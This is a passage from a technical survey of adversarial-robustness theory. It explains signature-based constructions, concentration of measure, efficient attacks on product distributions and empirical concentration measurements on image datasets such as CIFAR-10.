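They also suggest that the idea might extend to more natural tasks, because the number of ways to alter a long input is exponentially large. This is a weak reason, since a huge search space can still be easy to search. Photographs can be altered in an enormous number of ways, yet the attack of Liu and colleagues often found a successful alteration within 50 queries. In the signature scheme, forgery is hard because a partly correct signature doesn't help an attacker complete it. Image classifiers usually do provide information that helps an attacker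 improve a partly successful alteration, and gradient-based attacks use it.

Their other reason is that some trained networks seem to resist known attacks at perturbation sizes where nobody can certify that they are robust. Adversarial examples may exist at those sizes but be hard to find, or the certificates may be too cautious, or the attacks too weak. Nobody has yet shown how to certify an ordinary image network against limited attackers only.

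Later work has done more to strengthen the theory than to move it towards natural tasks. In *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022) designed a task in which the classifier always returns a label and the attacker's limits affect how large a model has to be. Each input contains two copies of its one-bit label. One is signed, and the other is masked so that only a model that has stored a long string P can read it.

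The supplier encodes the signed copy with a list-decodable code, whose decoder returns a short list of candidates that includes the original message even when there are too many errors to identify it uniquely. A polynomial-time attacker cannot forge a signature, so only the true label on the list has a valid one, and a model of constant size can pick it out. An unlimited attacker can add the opposite label with a forged signature. The model then needs the masked copy, so it must store about as many bits as P contains, which can be far more than the length of an input. Unlike Theorem 14, this lower bound holds for every small model, so choosing a better classifier does not get around it.

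*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020) constructs a task that a small classifier can solve robustly if the designer knows during training how the attacker's changes will be measured. It connects the difficulty of robust classification to cryptography against opponents with limited memory.

The signature-based construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* comes closer to natural tasks because it works with any existing classifier, but its hidden adversarial examples help a dishonest trainer rather than protect the user. For defences, the 2022 paper by Garg and colleagues calls it an open question whether such effects occur in real-world problems.

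## Input distributions where the attacker's limits do not help

The signature construction protects a classifier because its adversarial examples, though they exist, are too hard to find. This kind of protection is impossible on many of the distributions that theorists study. If the coordinates of an input are independent, an efficient attacker can make the classifier err on almost any input with about as many changes as an attacker with unlimited computing time needs.

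### Concentration of measure

When 10,000 fair coins are tossed, the number of heads averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so about 1% of outcomes have 5,117 heads or more. If a classifier errs on exactly these outcomes, changing 117 tails to heads turns an outcome with 5,000 heads into an error. Since 99% of outcomes have at least 4,884 heads, an attacker who may change 233 coins (2.3%) can raise the error rate from 1% to 99%.

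No other set of errors of the same size would make the classifier safer, because a classical theorem shows that every such set has at least as many outcomes within any given number of flips.

This is an example of concentration of measure: in a space with many independent coordinates, almost every point lies close to every set that isn't tiny. Mahloujifar and colleagues use a bound by Talagrand that covers every product distribution, meaning any distribution with independent coordinates. The coordinates need not be bits or have the same distribution. If the classifier's error set has probability α, the share of inputs within b changes of it is at least

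1 − e^(−b²/n)/α.

For n = 10,000 and α = 1%, 304 changes are enough to reach 99% of inputs. Reducing the classifier's error rate to one in a million raises this number only to 430.

Their existence theorem also covers other distances and distributions, such as points on a high-dimensional sphere or random permutations. It assumes that for any set with probability at least 1/2, all but a share of inputs smaller than α are within distance b of the set. If errors have probability at least α, then more than half of all inputs are within b of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b from every error would have probability at least 1/2, and by the assumption at least one error would be within b of one of them, which is a contradiction. Applying the assumption again, to the inputs within b of an error, shows that all but a share of inputs smaller than α are within 2b of an error.

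### Finding the changes efficiently

In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) showed how to find such changes in polynomial time for every product distribution under Hamming distance. They adapted an attack on protocols in which many parties jointly toss a coin.

The attacker goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it estimates the chance that the input would end up as an error if all later coordinates were drawn afresh. To do this, it draws many random completions and checks how many of them the classifier gets wrong. It then follows these rules:

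1. If some value of the current coordinate would raise the chance by at least a set threshold, use the best value found.
2. Otherwise, if the coordinate's actual value would lower the chance by at least the threshold, replace it with the best value found.
3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

For example, suppose a classifier takes five coin tosses as input and errs when at least four are heads, which happens 18.75% of the time. The input is tails, heads, tails, tails, heads, and the threshold is 10 percentage points.

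| Coin | Actual value | Chance of an error if heads | Chance of an error if tails | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | 31.25% | 6.25% | change to heads |
| 2 | heads | 50% | 12.5% | keep heads |
| 3 | tails | 75% | 25% | change to heads |
| 4 | tails | 100% | 50% | change to heads |
| 5 | heads | 100% | 100% | keep heads |

The attacker made three changes although two would have been enough, because it decided on the early coins without looking at the last one. Nearly every coin matters when there are only five, but when there are thousands, most barely affect the chance and the attacker leaves them alone.

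Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove that this attack raises the error rate from α to any chosen ε below 1 with an average of at most

(2/α) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ε)))

changes. The 1/α comes from the threshold. Coordinates that the attacker leaves alone still move the chance up or down by small amounts, which add up to about √n times the threshold. This total has to stay below α, or the chance could fall to zero, so the threshold must be around α/√n. Each deliberate increase may then gain only α/√n, and the attacker may need on the order of √n/α of them.

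For the 10,000 coins, with α = 1% and ε = 99%, the formula gives about 46,000 changes, more than there are coins. At this error rate, the formula is useful only when n is above about 212,000.

### Fewer changes and rarer errors

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed this weakness by measuring relative changes. Their attacker uses the best value if it multiplies the chance by at least e^λ, for some small λ, and replaces the actual value if keeping it would multiply the chance by e^(−λ) or less. The chance then never drops to zero, so if the estimates were exact, every input would end up as an error. In practice the attacker cannot estimate very small chances, so it gives up if the chance falls below a cutoff, which the proof shows rarely happens.

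To count the changes, the proof follows the logarithm of the chance, which rises from ln α to 0 over the whole input. Each change is worth at least λ, and the random movements cost at most λ²/2 per coordinate on average. Therefore

λ · (average number of changes) ≤ ln(1/α) + nλ²/2,

and the best choice of λ gives an average of at most √(2n · ln(1/α)) changes. For the 10,000 coins and α = 1%, that is 304, compared with 46,000 from the earlier formula. The first coin can raise the chance only from 1% to about 1.03%, which is just below the threshold, so the attacker leaves it alone. It starts to intervene when too many tails have lowered the chance, or when fewer coins remain and each matters more.

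The main theorem states that, for any product distribution with n coordinates and any set of probability at least α, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/(1 − ε). With probability at least ε, it moves a random input into the set with O(√(n · ln(1/(α(1 − ε))))) changes. This number of changes matches, up to a constant factor, what an attacker with unlimited time can guarantee. In the example, the proof implies that at most 1% of inputs need more than about 610 changes.

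If a classifier on a product distribution has a noticeable natural error rate, no hardness assumption can protect it against changes of this size. Limits on the attacker's computing time can help only within the theorem's constant factor, or at smaller radii, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The results for other distances are less complete. For independent Gaussian coordinates, Etesami and colleagues obtain the same bound when distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Under Euclidean distance, their algorithm needs a radius of about n^(1/4) times a power of log n, although adversarial examples exist within a radius that doesn't grow with n. At n = 10,000, if the error set has probability 1%, 99% of inputs are within 4.65 of an error, while n^(1/4) alone is 10. The theorem does not settle whether a hardness assumption could help between these radii.

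### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs samples from the input distribution, answers to adaptive queries, and the true labels of inputs it creates, which let it recognise errors. It can work without the classifier's parameters.

The security game of Garg and colleagues does not give the attacker these labels. The attacker can instead choose a label that the classifier often returns and steer the input towards it. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that their method also works for such prediction changes. These changes count as wins in the game of Garg and colleagues, because the challenger compares the output with the label of the *original* input. The attacker would win even against a classifier that never errs, but only because the changes are large enough to alter the true label.

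The number of queries is polynomial but large. In the example, the attacker needs roughly 100,000 random completions to estimate a 1% chance accurately enough to compare it with the threshold. With 10,000 coins, one attack could take over a billion queries. A query budget could therefore stop this attack, even though a hardness assumption could not.

Etesami and colleagues also show that an attacker who tries only nearby inputs does much worse. Suppose the classifier errs when at least 5,117 of the 10,000 coins match a secret pattern. A typical input has 5,000 matches and needs 117 more to cause an error. If the attacker flips 300 coins without knowing the pattern, about half the flips add a match and the rest remove one. The number of matches usually changes by only around 17, and the chance of gaining 117 is less than one in a hundred billion.

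Adaptive queries don't help this attacker. It can stop at the first error, and every answer before then is the same, so it could choose all its queries in advance. For random bits, Etesami and colleagues prove that no such attacker with polynomially many queries can raise the error rate of every classifier by a constant amount. The efficient algorithm avoids this limit by querying random completions, most of which differ from the original input in thousands of places. These queries would be hard for a server to reject as suspicious, because on a product distribution they look much like ordinary inputs.

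The theorem also requires errors to be common enough for the attacker to find some by sampling. Without this condition, a hardness assumption can separate efficient attackers from those with unlimited time, even on a product distribution. For example, a classifier of random bits might err only when a one-way function maps the first 128 bits to a certain stored value, which gives it a natural error rate of around 2⁻¹²⁸. An attacker with unlimited time can invert the function and turn any input into an error by flipping at most 128 bits, but an efficient attacker cannot, even if it knows all the parameters.

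### Why signed inputs escape

The algorithm depends on independent coordinates. When the attacker changes an early coordinate, the distribution of the later ones stays the same, so the algorithm's estimates from random completions still apply to the modified input. In a signed photograph, changing one bit invalidates the signature that follows, so random completions give no useful estimate for the modified input.

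Etesami and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent coordinates, but in a setting where each later coordinate is drawn only after the attacker has changed the earlier ones. This setting fits a coin-tossing protocol that is still running. For a signed photograph, it would mean that the supplier signs the altered version.

### Photographs

The pixels of a photograph also depend on one another, so the theorem for product distributions does not apply to them. Photographs may still be vulnerable, because some distributions with dependent coordinates, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere, are concentrated too.

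The labels give a better reason to doubt that photographs are concentrated. In a concentrated space, nearly every input is close to every class that isn't tiny, so small changes can turn almost any input into a genuine member of another class. Photographs don't seem to behave like this. For example, a tenth of the photographs in CIFAR-10 show cats. If no allowed change can turn a picture of something else into a picture of a cat, a classifier that errs on all cats and nothing else has an adversarial risk of 10%, the same as its natural error rate. In a concentrated space, its adversarial risk would be close to 100%.

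Concentration depends on the distance measure as well as the distribution. Work on images usually limits the largest change to any pixel value, while the theorems for product distributions count how many coordinates change. A distribution with independent coordinates need not be concentrated when distance is the largest change to any coordinate. Take 784 independent Gaussian coordinates and a classifier that errs when the first coordinate is unusually large, which happens 5% of the time. An attacker who may shift every coordinate by a full standard deviation raises the error rate only to 26%, because shifting the other 783 has no effect.

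Two papers have tried to measure concentration in real image collections. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (*Empirically Measuring Concentration*, 2019) looked for an error set that contains about the same fraction of images as a good classifier gets wrong, and that grows as little as possible when all images within the perturbation radius are added. They covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, 2021) instead separated the error set from the other images with a single flat boundary. The table shows the size of each set on test images before and after adding the images within the radius.

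| Data set and radius | Boxes | Flat boundary |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the adversarial risk that concentration forces on a classifier with about 5% natural error is therefore at most about 6%. Real networks have far higher adversarial risk. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues cite a network trained on adversarial examples that had 12.70% natural error and 52.96% error under attack.

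The first method also suggested that the best MNIST network was close to the limit, with 10.70% error under attack compared with an estimated minimum of 8.28%. The later results indicate that the gap looked this small mostly because the method had failed to find better sets. On artificial Gaussian data, where the correct answer is 84.13%, using a flat boundary gave 84.18%, while every set found using boxes grew to 100%.

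These measurements rule out concentration as the main cause of adversarial examples on these image collections, as Prescott and colleagues conclude. They don't show that anyone can learn a robust classifier. Each figure describes a classifier that errs only on the chosen set, and building it would require knowing the true label of every image. That set is also shaped so that few images lie near it, while the errors of a trained network may lie much closer to ordinary images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that estimates of the limit on robustness should account for labels as well as images.

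Another approach studies images from a generative model, a program that turns random noise into images. If the noise is Gaussian and small changes to it change the image only slightly, the images inherit some of the noise's concentration. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) extends such limits on robustness to models that generate each class separately and estimates them under Euclidean distance. But Prescott and colleagues caution that generated images may differ from real ones.

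The theorems do apply to the training set in image classification, because its examples are drawn independently. An attacker who may replace some of them with other correctly labelled examples can run the same algorithm on the training set. Suppose that 1% of random training sets of 50,000 photographs would produce a classifier that mislabels one particular picture. By the bound of Etesami and colleagues, the attacker could make that mistake nearly certain by replacing about 680 examples on average, if the learning algorithm is deterministic. In practice, computing limits would still protect the classifier's owner, because the attacker would have to train hundreds of thousands of networks for each estimate, one for every random completion.
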